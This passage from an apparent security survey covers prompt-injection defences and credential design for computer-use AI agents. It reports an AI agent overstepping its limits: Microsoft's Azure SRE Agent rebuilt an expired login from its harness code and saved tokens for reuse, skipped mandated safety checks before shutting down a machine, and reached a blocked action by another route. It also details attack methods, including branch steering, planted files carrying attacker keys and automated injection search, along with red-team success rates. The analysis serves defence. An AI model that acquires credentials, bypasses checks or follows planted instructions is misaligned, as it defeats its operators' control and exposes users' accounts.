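Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate the worst case, in most of the attacks the test software replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's as soon as the model read the planted instruction. The attack figures below therefore measure how much an attacker can still do once the model has followed the instruction, not how often real injections work.

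| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeding, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
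| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |

SPIDES stopped every attack but lowered task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the undefended agent when it read passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that text. The extra model calls roughly doubled the cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

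The zeros depend on two generous assumptions. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and knew they were right, and they simulated a user who approves every safe request and refuses every unsafe one. SPIDES also works from a text version of the page, so it can't yet protect an agent that works from screenshots.

### Planning without seeing the screen

Another way to keep an attacker out of the user's other accounts is to decide every step before the agent reads anything. CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that use software tools, has one model write a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted content but can't change the plan. This approach is hard to apply to computer use, because where to click next normally depends on what is on the screen.

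Foerster and colleagues get around this by having the planner write a program with a branch for each thing the screen might show, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one or scrolling down if the search button isn't visible. While the program runs, the second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions, such as where a button is or whether the login page has loaded. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half the code never ran.

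A planted instruction can't add a step to such a plan. If the plan for a mail task has no step that opens the bank's website, the instruction can't make the agent go there.

The design substantially reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. On 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved undefended, the design solved 28% at the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The researchers also report an improvement of up to 19% for smaller models, but they gave the design three attempts. On its first attempt with the small model UI-TARS, it solved 51 of 339 tasks, while UI-TARS alone solved 60. Better planning models should help, since the choice of planning model made more difference than the choice of model looking at the screen. The design used almost twice as many tokens as an undefended agent.

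Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in their manager's latest email, the planner can't determine the steps without reading it.

An attacker who can guess the plan can exploit it, in an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most browsing plans include a step to close a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advert. The second model found the fake notice, the program clicked it, and the browser went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code caught the attack in simple adverts but not in more elaborate ones. In another attack, small changes to an advert's pixels made the second model give the wrong location for a button, and checks by independent models didn't catch it.

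Branch steering is still much weaker than an ordinary hijack. To steal money this way, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, and probably has to fool the second model several times in a row. CELLMATE could also limit the damage, because it would block the request to the attacker's site whatever the cookie notice looked like.

### Who writes the rules

CELLMATE and SPIDES both depend on web developers to describe their own sites. Meng and colleagues think developers have good reason to do this because they want to protect their users and already maintain similar files. They compare an agent sitemap to Content Security Policy, a list of the sources from which a page may load scripts and other content.

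That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because sites have adopted Content Security Policy slowly and incompletely, as Iqbal (2026) notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. Meng and colleagues themselves doubt that websites will soon offer agents purpose-built connections, and point out that encrypted web connections took about two decades to reach most sites. Agent sitemaps could spread just as slowly.

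An employer could also write its own sitemaps for the few services its agents use, and volunteers could maintain public ones, as they already do with lists for ad blockers. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for 51 of GitLab's functions, using its public source code. Outsiders would find this harder for a bank, and someone would have to update the file whenever the site changed.

Mistakes in these files can go unnoticed. If a sitemap leaves out a request, CELLMATE gives that request no protection beyond the browser's own. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any element that neither has nor inherits a label as trusted and public, including a comment section that the operator forgot to label.

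Labelling is also difficult because a site's operator doesn't write everything on the page. Adverts, chat windows and other outside services often run scripts that add content directly. Iqbal found that a browser's usual method wrongly attributed 58.7% of outside elements to the site on 1,270 real web pages. Chrome's agent hides frames from unrelated origins, but content that an outside script adds to the page has the site's own origin, so the agent still sees it.

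Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element, so nobody has to label them. It then shows the model one element at a time, which prevents an advert's text from influencing what the model does with the checkout button. The user has to consent before the agent acts on any outside element. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. Each attack that got past INTACT's planner led only to a request for consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. However, INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, so it would presumably not mark a hostile email in a webmail inbox as untrusted.

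The rules based only on origins avoid most of this labour, since every page already has an origin. But an origin is an imperfect stand-in for an account. Gmail and Google Docs have different origins, so SOPGuard would interrupt a user who wanted to copy a paragraph from one to the other within a single Google account. Someone signed in to a personal and a work Gmail account in the same browser has two accounts at one origin, and SOPGuard would let text pass between them. Google Docs and Google Forms also share an origin, so a hijacked agent could copy a private document into an attacker's form without triggering a prompt.

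### Attacks that stay within one site

A rule that restricts transfers between origins can't stop an attack that stays within one site. In the Instagram attack, for example, Trail of Bits found that the agent could send the stolen data through Instagram's own chat, which the firm's proposed rule would allow.

Zverev and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a social network they had built. A direct message told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. With SOPGuard, the attack succeeded in all 25 runs without triggering a prompt, because the data never left the site. SPIDES stopped it every time. Its rules let the agent type the address into the profile, since the site was already allowed to read it, but blocked the agent from clicking "Save changes" because a stranger's message had influenced that decision.

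CELLMATE could also stop this attack if the policy allowed the agent to read messages but not edit the profile. Limits on actions help within a single account as well as between accounts, but they fail when the attack and the task need the same action. Like Airlock, CELLMATE would let a hijacked agent with permission to send mail forward the inbox to a stranger.

SPIDES can stop the forwarding only by making ordinary replies harder. A useful reply depends on the content of the incoming email, which is untrusted, so under SPIDES the user would have to approve almost every reply to a stranger before the agent sent it. Some users might want that anyway, but it would bring back frequent prompts for the agent's most common action.

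### Tasks that must cross sites

Trail of Bits' rule would prevent 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks in the SPIDES tests, because those tasks required the agent to move information between sites. People most need an agent with several accounts for these tasks, since a tool built into the mail service can already summarise mail.

SOPGuard lets an agent carry information from one site to another if the user approves. In one task, the agent had to check whether a discount on a speaker was genuine by looking up the speaker's usual price on another site. It only had to carry over the product's name, which was not secret, but SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, with 33 prompts in total. SPIDES completed 21 of the 25 runs without any prompts, because nothing untrusted had influenced the search.

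Over the whole set of tasks, however, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard needed fewer because it doesn't check for same-site leaks or harmful actions that don't move data between sites. When Zverev and colleagues added enough approval prompts to the other systems to match SPIDES's protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with up to eight approvals per task.

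A prompt about moving data between sites can also be hard to judge. A user who has asked the agent to post a meeting summary from Gmail to Slack will expect a prompt naming those two sites. If a hijacked agent were about to post a password reset code to the same Slack channel, the prompt would name the same two sites. The user is much more likely to spot the difference if the prompt shows the text to be sent, as OpenAI's does when its agent is about to pass information to a third party.

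All these systems also leave the browser with full access to each account. CELLMATE can block a request to delete a project, but the session cookie still permits the deletion. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't change the browser's settings, open its developer tools or read local files. An agent with a terminal could break that assumption by copying the cookie and sending the request from another program, bypassing CELLMATE's extension.

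## The case for giving the agent its own limited credentials

Supporters of this approach think an agent should have its own credentials instead of borrowing its user's full login. Those credentials should permit only what the work requires, and the owner should be able to cancel them without locking the user out. A credential that can't delete projects, for example, is safer than a browser guard that blocks the deletion, because the service refuses the request no matter what the agent clicks or which program sends it.

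### What goes wrong with a borrowed login

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about identity for AI agents, says that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, despite decades of advice not to share them. One problem is accountability. If an agent pays an invoice through its user's login, the service's records show that the user paid it. This matters most in fields like finance and health care, where organisations may have to prove who did what.

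Developers often instead give agents an API key, a fixed string that lets a program use a service. NIST doesn't think this is much better. The key works for anyone who has it, usually gives broad access, and tends to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A separate identity doesn't help much if it has too many rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

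### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests. Suppose an agent needs a list of unpaid invoices from an accounting service that has an API, an interface through which programs can send requests without using the screen. The process goes like this:

1. The owner gives the real key to the broker, along with rules about which requests may use it.
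2. The agent's program asks for the invoices, leaving out the key or putting a placeholder where it would go.
3. The sandbox sends all outgoing traffic to the broker, which checks the destination and the type of request against the rules.
4. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and forwards it to the accounting service.
5. The service returns the invoices, and the broker passes them to the agent.

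The key never enters the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't leak it. A thief with a copy of the key could use it from any computer and make requests the broker would refuse. An attacker who controls only the agent has to go through the broker, and loses access when the owner stops the agent.

LangChain's *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* describes a commercial product that works this way. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker supply short-lived ones for the current task. The supervisors in Airlock and OpenShell are natural places for a broker because they already handle the agent's outgoing requests.

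The agent must not be able to reach the broker's files. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, offers a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. It puts the agent in an operating-system sandbox, where the agent can't read the broker's files or the user's stored credentials and can use the network only through the broker.

A broker should also reject credentials that it didn't supply. Anthropic learned this from an attack on Claude Cowork. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to that account. Cowork's network proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work.

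Anthropic fixed this with a token that it already issued to each Cowork virtual machine. The token lasts for one session, has fewer rights than the user's login, and can be cancelled separately. The proxy now forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that token. This protects the route to Anthropic, but it doesn't limit what Claude can do on other websites where the user has signed in.

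### Azure SRE Agent

In August 2026, Microsoft described what it had learned from a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Originally, the agent's code, its credentials and the harness that controlled it were on one machine. In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired partway through a task. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login process and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to disk so it could reuse them.

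The agent was trying to finish its work, with no attacker involved, when it replaced the credential Microsoft gave it with one it had obtained itself. A short expiry time is therefore not enough if the agent can get a new token by asking someone.

Microsoft moved the tools and any code the model writes into a microVM, and kept the harness and credentials outside. Existing programs such as git still ask for a credential in the usual way, but they receive a handle, a string that is useless until a proxy outside the microVM exchanges it for a real credential. Each handle has four limits:

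- It works only during the tool call that requested it.
- It works only for the approved destination, so a handle for one code repository is no use for another.
- It permits only the approved operation, such as uploading changes to one branch of a project.
- It works once.

Microsoft's *Security overview*, part of the product's documentation, is less consistent about this. It states that the proxy attaches the tokens and that tool code never handles them. But in its step-by-step description, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, where other code might be able to read it. The damage should still be small, since the tokens for individual tool calls work only once.

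Handles can't protect a secret that reaches the agent as ordinary data. In one case, the agent found a credential in a customer's code, copied it into its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees them.

A limited credential also doesn't prevent an agent from taking a permitted action when it shouldn't. Microsoft had told the agent to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, when the logging service failed after the third check, the agent decided that the situation resembled an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. For now, the agent can read freely, but it needs approval to change anything and can't delete anything. Microsoft is building a check based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk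 changes can go ahead without a person's approval.

Microsoft doesn't report how often the new controls have stopped a harmful action. It says it has found gaps in them, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action another way. The account is better evidence that agents misuse credentials without an attacker than it is that this design prevents the misuse.

### Why screens are harder

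Brokers suit APIs because every request carries a credential, which the broker can add as it forwards the request. A website usually requires a password only once and uses the session cookie after that.

An agent can log in without seeing the password, so it can't leak the password if it is hijacked. OpenAI's cloud browser takes the password from a secure form that the agent's model can't see, and 1Password's extension fills in a password only on the sites saved for it. Some sites also require the password again before changing security settings, which stops a hijacked agent from changing them unless the password manager fills it in again.

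Hiding the password from the agent doesn't limit what it can do after the login, because its browser then has a live session that can do whatever the account can do. If a user signs an agent in to a bank to download a statement, the agent can probably use the same session to make a payment.

A broker could in principle hold the session cookie too. It would remove the cookie from the site's reply after login, store it, and add it to later requests. An agent with a terminal then couldn't copy the cookie and use it elsewhere, and the broker's rules would apply to every program in the sandbox. But the agent could still do anything the account can do unless the broker could recognise and block particular requests. To do that, the broker would need a description of what each request does, which CELLMATE's sitemaps are meant to provide.

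### Ways to limit a session

#### A separate account

A separate account with fewer rights is the best solution for an agent that works through a screen. A company might give the agent its own login to the accounting software, with permission to enter invoices but not approve payments. The service enforces this limit, so it holds whatever the agent clicks. The company can also see in the records which changes the agent made, and can suspend the agent's account without affecting any employee.

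Separate accounts also keep an employee's password-reset codes away from the agent. A support agent with its own mailbox that receives only customers' questions can still leak those messages, but it can't use the mailbox to take over the employee's accounts.

Somebody has to choose the agent's access rights carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs to read only those of the person asking.

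#### Scoped tokens

A scoped token is a revocable credential that permits only certain actions for a limited time. Many services issue these tokens through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. The user approves the access on the service's own page, and the service issues a token with those permissions. The agent never gets the password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password. The user has to approve the access personally, because agents in Hossen's tests approved such requests when a web page told them to.

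The available permissions are often too broad. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a permission in much more detail. In principle, a token could then permit a single payment of a given amount to a given recipient. Another extension requires the program to prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key.

Expiry is useful mainly against stolen tokens. Someone who finds a one-hour token in a log the next day can do little with it, but a hijacked agent may need only a few seconds to do harm.

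The service should also check permissions before each action. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer support agent gets its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can therefore use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Scoped tokens mostly work with APIs. A website's session cookie usually carries all the user's rights, so scoped tokens do little to limit an agent that works through the screen.

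#### Signing in for one task

The user can start each task in an empty browser, sign in only to the account that task needs, and sign out at the end. This prevents sessions from building up as they did in Operator. Signing out matters because deleting the browser removes only the local copy of the session cookie, and the service may keep accepting a stolen copy until the session expires.

While the task is running, a hijacked agent can still do anything the account permits. Someone also has to be present to sign in, which is inconvenient for overnight work.

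#### A browser without the user's cookies

A new login for each task works well with Trail of Bits' recommendation to give the agent a browser that has none of the user's cookies. Many tasks, such as comparing prices or reading documentation, never need an account, and an injection during one of them can't reach the user's mail.

Running the agent in a separate browser also keeps it from reading or changing the user's browsing history. Trail of Bits found that planted text could make some agents fill the history with pages of the attacker's choice, which might include illegal content.

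#### A narrow tool

Where a service has an API, its owner can give the agent a tool that does one job instead of access to the screen. A tool that only lists invoices cannot approve a payment, and a broker can keep the tool's token outside the sandbox.

This could also help with mail, which the other designs handle badly. If a tool can save drafts but not send them, a hijacked agent can't forward the inbox to a stranger through that tool. It could write a misleading draft, but a person would have to send it. The user has to review every message, as under SPIDES, but reading a draft before sending it is more familiar than answering a security prompt.

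### Official guidance

The 1 May guidance from six agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), supports separate credentials. Under the guidance, developers should build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A principal is anything a system can give permissions to, such as a person or a program. The organisation should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and any authority they pass to another agent should expire.

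The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation that followed this strictly couldn't use many products already on sale, because they work in the user's own mail and bank accounts.

NIST is working on more practical advice. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would produce a guide with examples built from commercial products. They also asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf.

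The paper received more than 600 responses. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September, and in late October it published the second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the project itself has moved slowly. It was still described as "planned" in the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

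The first phase will cover only agents inside companies, where administrators have more control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues may cover agents for individuals in a later phase. For now, the project will offer little help to a person who wants an agent to use their personal bank account.

### A principal of its own or an extension of the user

These organisations don't all agree on whose authority an agent should have. Anthropic describes it as an open question whether an agent should be a principal with its own permissions or an extension of the user that inherits the user's permissions.

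Treating the agent as an extension of the user is easier, because it works with the accounts people already have. It also makes sense for personal tasks. An agent that answers someone's mail has to read it, so a separate account would need access to the same messages. And nobody can use the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves, because the agent has no rights beyond the user's.

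An agent that uses an employee's account inherits all of the employee's access. An employee who needs help with one spreadsheet may also have access to payroll, and the agent then has it too. With its own credentials, the agent could have access to the spreadsheet alone.

But an agent with its own permissions can become a confused deputy when several people share it. If a team's agent can restart servers, a junior employee who isn't allowed to restart them might ask the agent to do it. Microsoft therefore chooses the tools, memory and credentials available in each session according to the role of the person asking. Its rule is that the environment may reduce the caller's authority, but the agent must never increase it. Access to shared memory also needs to depend on role, because a junior employee could otherwise leave instructions there that affect an administrator's session.

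A service could combine the two approaches by recording both the agent and the person it is working for, and permitting only actions that both are allowed to take. If the user can read and pay invoices and the agent can read invoices and write reports, the agent can only read invoices when working for that user. This limits what a hijacked agent can do and stops the user from gaining the agent's rights. NIST favours something similar, in which agents have their own credentials but their rights are tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

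Azure SRE Agent can use both its own identity and the user's credentials. According to Microsoft, it first tries an operation with its own identity. If it lacks permission, it shows the user the details and asks for approval. If the user approves, the operation runs with the user's credentials, which the system then discards. This is convenient, and the agent needs few permanent rights. But a hijacked agent could trigger the prompt by attempting an operation beyond its own rights, and the limit would then hold only if the user refused.

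*NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) sets out 1Password's view that agent identity is several problems. A service may need to identify the agent, check what software it is running, enrol it, and authenticate it each time. If these were solved, the service could reliably tell which agent is making a request, but someone would still have to decide what that agent may do.

### Services that offer no limited access

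The main objection is that the service has to offer limited accounts. One of the main reasons companies want computer-use agents is to operate software with no convenient API, and that software may not offer limited accounts either. A supplier's old web portal may have one login per customer, with full rights. Even if the portal allows a second user, it may charge for one or give every user the same permissions.

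The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, wrote in its response to NIST that agents and their users expect detailed control over access, but that the systems for providing it are "still maturing".

Consumer services are a harder case. NIST notes that a business has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give an agent its own sign-in linked to the user's identity.

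Supporters can reply that workplace software is often better than this. Many business services already have roles for temporary staff or outside accountants that an administrator can give to an agent. NIST argues that companies can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens using existing standards, and that many haven't bothered to. This is a good reply for a company that chooses its own software, but it doesn't help with the supplier's portal.

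If a service offers only accounts with full permissions, the owner can use a broker or a system like CELLMATE, which can refuse dangerous requests before they reach the site. This is weaker than a limited account because the credential still permits everything, so the protection fails if an attacker bypasses the broker or system. The owner can also sign in for one task at a time, or keep the most sensitive accounts away from the agent.

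NIST expects consumers to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. At present, setting up a limited account can take an administrator's time and some knowledge of the service's permissions, while letting an agent use an open session takes no effort.

Limited credentials help only if the agent can't find more powerful ones. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If an agent has a read-only token but runs in the user's own account on a laptop, it may also be able to read the user's saved keys and browser cookies. An agent with limited credentials therefore still needs a sandbox.

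## How often injected instructions still succeed

The case for one signed-in computer depends on hijacks being rare. If training and automatic checks stopped nearly every planted instruction, an owner might accept the risk of one hijack exposing ten accounts. Supporters of the other three views assume that some attacks will get through. Both sides can find supporting figures, even in the results Anthropic published in September 2026 for a single model, Claude Opus 5, which range from 0% to 91% depending on the test.

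### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted, so it depends on what the tester counts as one attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a computer-use test in which Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. The two were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 14% of scenarios.

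When an attacker sends one email to a thousand strangers, the rate per attempt estimates what share of their agents will follow its instructions. The rate per scenario is more relevant when the attacker has picked one victim and can keep writing to them.

A third measure is the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees the model's response and rewrites the text before trying again.

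Repetition alone could explain this difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. Adapting the text should raise the figure further, yet Anthropic's is lower. Rounding may be part of the reason, since a true rate of 0.06% would give about 6%. The other likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, so many of the later attempts are wasted.

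Figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the clustering more clearly. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, a single attack on it in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

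### The late-2026 figures

Anthropic's September tests covered four models. For computer use, the table gives results without the company's injection detectors, which scan what the agent reads before the model acts on it. The browser test ran inside Claude Cowork, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. All the models had "thinking" on, so they reasoned before acting.

| Model | Computer use, attempts | Computer use, scenarios | Browser without safeguards, attempts | Browser without safeguards, scenarios | Browser with auto mode, attempts |
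|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Sonnet 5 did best in the browser test but much worse than Fable 5.1 in the desktop test, so a company can't assume that a model that resists injections in one environment will resist them equally well in another. Turning thinking off raised the rate of successful injections against Opus 5 on the desktop from 0.18% to 3.57%.

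The detectors made no difference to Fable 5.1 or to Opus 5 with thinking on the desktop. Auto mode, which combines the detectors with a second model that checks each action, did much better in the browser, where it stopped all 29 attacks that had succeeded against Fable 5.1. Cowork always runs the detectors, so the last column is closer to what users of the browser product experience.

That column is the best evidence for the signed-in computer, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of such scenarios. More importantly, Anthropic tested the newer models with attacks that red teamers had earlier developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody in this test had practised against auto mode itself.

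Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, so Fable 5.1 is no longer the company's newest model.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's October results, so roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect attack, the malicious instruction is in something the agent reads, which is the danger for an agent with access to someone's mailbox.

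Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If OpenAI kept its tests the same, the new model cut direct failures by about 80% but indirect failures by only about a quarter. This fits the NCSC's argument that models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. A direct attack at least arrives in the user's message, which is marked as coming from the user.

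OpenAI's 2.87% and Anthropic's 0.07% are not directly comparable because the companies used different attackers and different tasks. OpenAI trained its own attacking model, GPT-Red. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the odds of a real breach.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows a fairer comparison between companies. The firm built it with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. The attacks came from public competitions in which people tried to trick agents into irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios that transferred well between models, then ran them on newer models.

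Attackers succeeded least often against Fable 5.1, at 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these results, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards.

Fable 5.1, the most resistant model in the comparison, was most vulnerable when it worked through a screen, the kind of work that needs a signed-in computer. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of cases where the agent used software tools.

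Google has since released stronger models than Gemini 3.7 Flash. PromptArmor, a security firm with an interest in finding such attacks, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. A successful attack shows that the model isn't immune, but comparing it with the other models would require a success rate.

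### How much depends on the attacker

The most useful results in Anthropic's September card are for coding, because Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on a wider range of attacks.

| Model, with thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
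| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe against a weaker attacker but failed nine times in ten against a stronger one. Even with detectors on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that nobody has attacked it very well yet.

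Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated failures make discovery more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 57% or 91% as a forecast. But a real attacker can also practise, since anyone can subscribe to the same product and set up a mailbox. And because Gray Swan built the stronger attacker for coding, Anthropic's low desktop figures don't show how the same models would do against an equally improved attacker in desktop tasks.

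New attacks also changed the results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. By September, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the reported set, the success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8%.

A product may also send some requests to a different model. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content, and when they block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the browser test without safeguards, these older models handled only about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Against the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack came through the older models, and Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without being hijacked.

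That is probably partly good news for Fable 5.1. But the classifier reacts to content that looks like hacking, as many injected instructions do, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have contained the milder attacks. The distinction hardly matters to the account owner, because whichever model reads the page has access to the same logged-in sessions.

### Tests by outside researchers

Outsiders can check little of what companies report from their own tests, so independent benchmarks are valuable even though they tend to cover older models. In *REDTEAMCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a test around a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system and connected it to working copies of a forum like Reddit, a chat service like Slack and an online file store. The agent's actions could not reach the real internet.

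The researchers combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing a program or setting up a project, with 24 harmful goals, including sending out local files, altering data and making the machine unusable. Each pairing had four versions, which varied how detailed the user's request was and whether the attacker wrote in plain language or code, for 864 cases in all. The attacker could put text only where an ordinary user of the site could, such as in a comment, a message or a shared file.

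In the main test, the researchers placed the agent directly on the page with the planted text, because some agents got lost on the way there and would otherwise have seemed safe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the harmful goal in 42.9% of cases and Operator in 7.6%, though neither model is current any more. In a more realistic version, where the agent had to navigate the whole task itself, the rates were 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% for Opus 4.6.

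Agents attempted the attack even more often than they completed it, with attempt rates of up to 92.5%. Some of the older agents were therefore protected only by their lack of skill, and could have become more dangerous as they became more capable. Opus 4.6 was both more capable than Opus 4.5 and harder to hijack, so training can more than offset this effect, but it must continue to do so as agents improve.

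Fable 5.1's 0.07% on the desktop is far below 50%, and newer models have clearly improved a great deal, but the two tests are not equally difficult. Liao and colleagues deliberately matched the attack to the user's request. For example, when a user asks an agent to install a program by following advice on a forum, the agent is supposed to follow instructions written by strangers, and the attacker adds one harmful step to the real ones. The agent would fail the task if it ignored every instruction on the page, so it has to judge which steps a sensible person would follow, which isn't always obvious even to a person. The four extra defences the researchers tried didn't provide adequate protection.

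A benchmark made of fixed attacks also goes out of date quickly. One example is WASP, the set of attacks on GitLab and Reddit that Meng and colleagues used to test CELLMATE. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *MUZZLE* that WASP's creators wrote the instructions themselves and chose by hand each page and where to plant the text. Each attack is tried once. An agent that resists has shown that it can handle those instructions in those places, and a developer can train a model until it passes without making it much safer against other attacks.

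MUZZLE searches for attacks automatically. It runs the agent on a harmless task and records which parts of each page the agent focuses on. It then plants an instruction in the most promising place, writing the text to suit the task and the agent's recorded reasoning. If the attack fails, another model analyzes the failure, and MUZZLE tries different wording or a different place. In this design, the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent, because they can study a copy on their own computer and then post the finished text through an ordinary user account.

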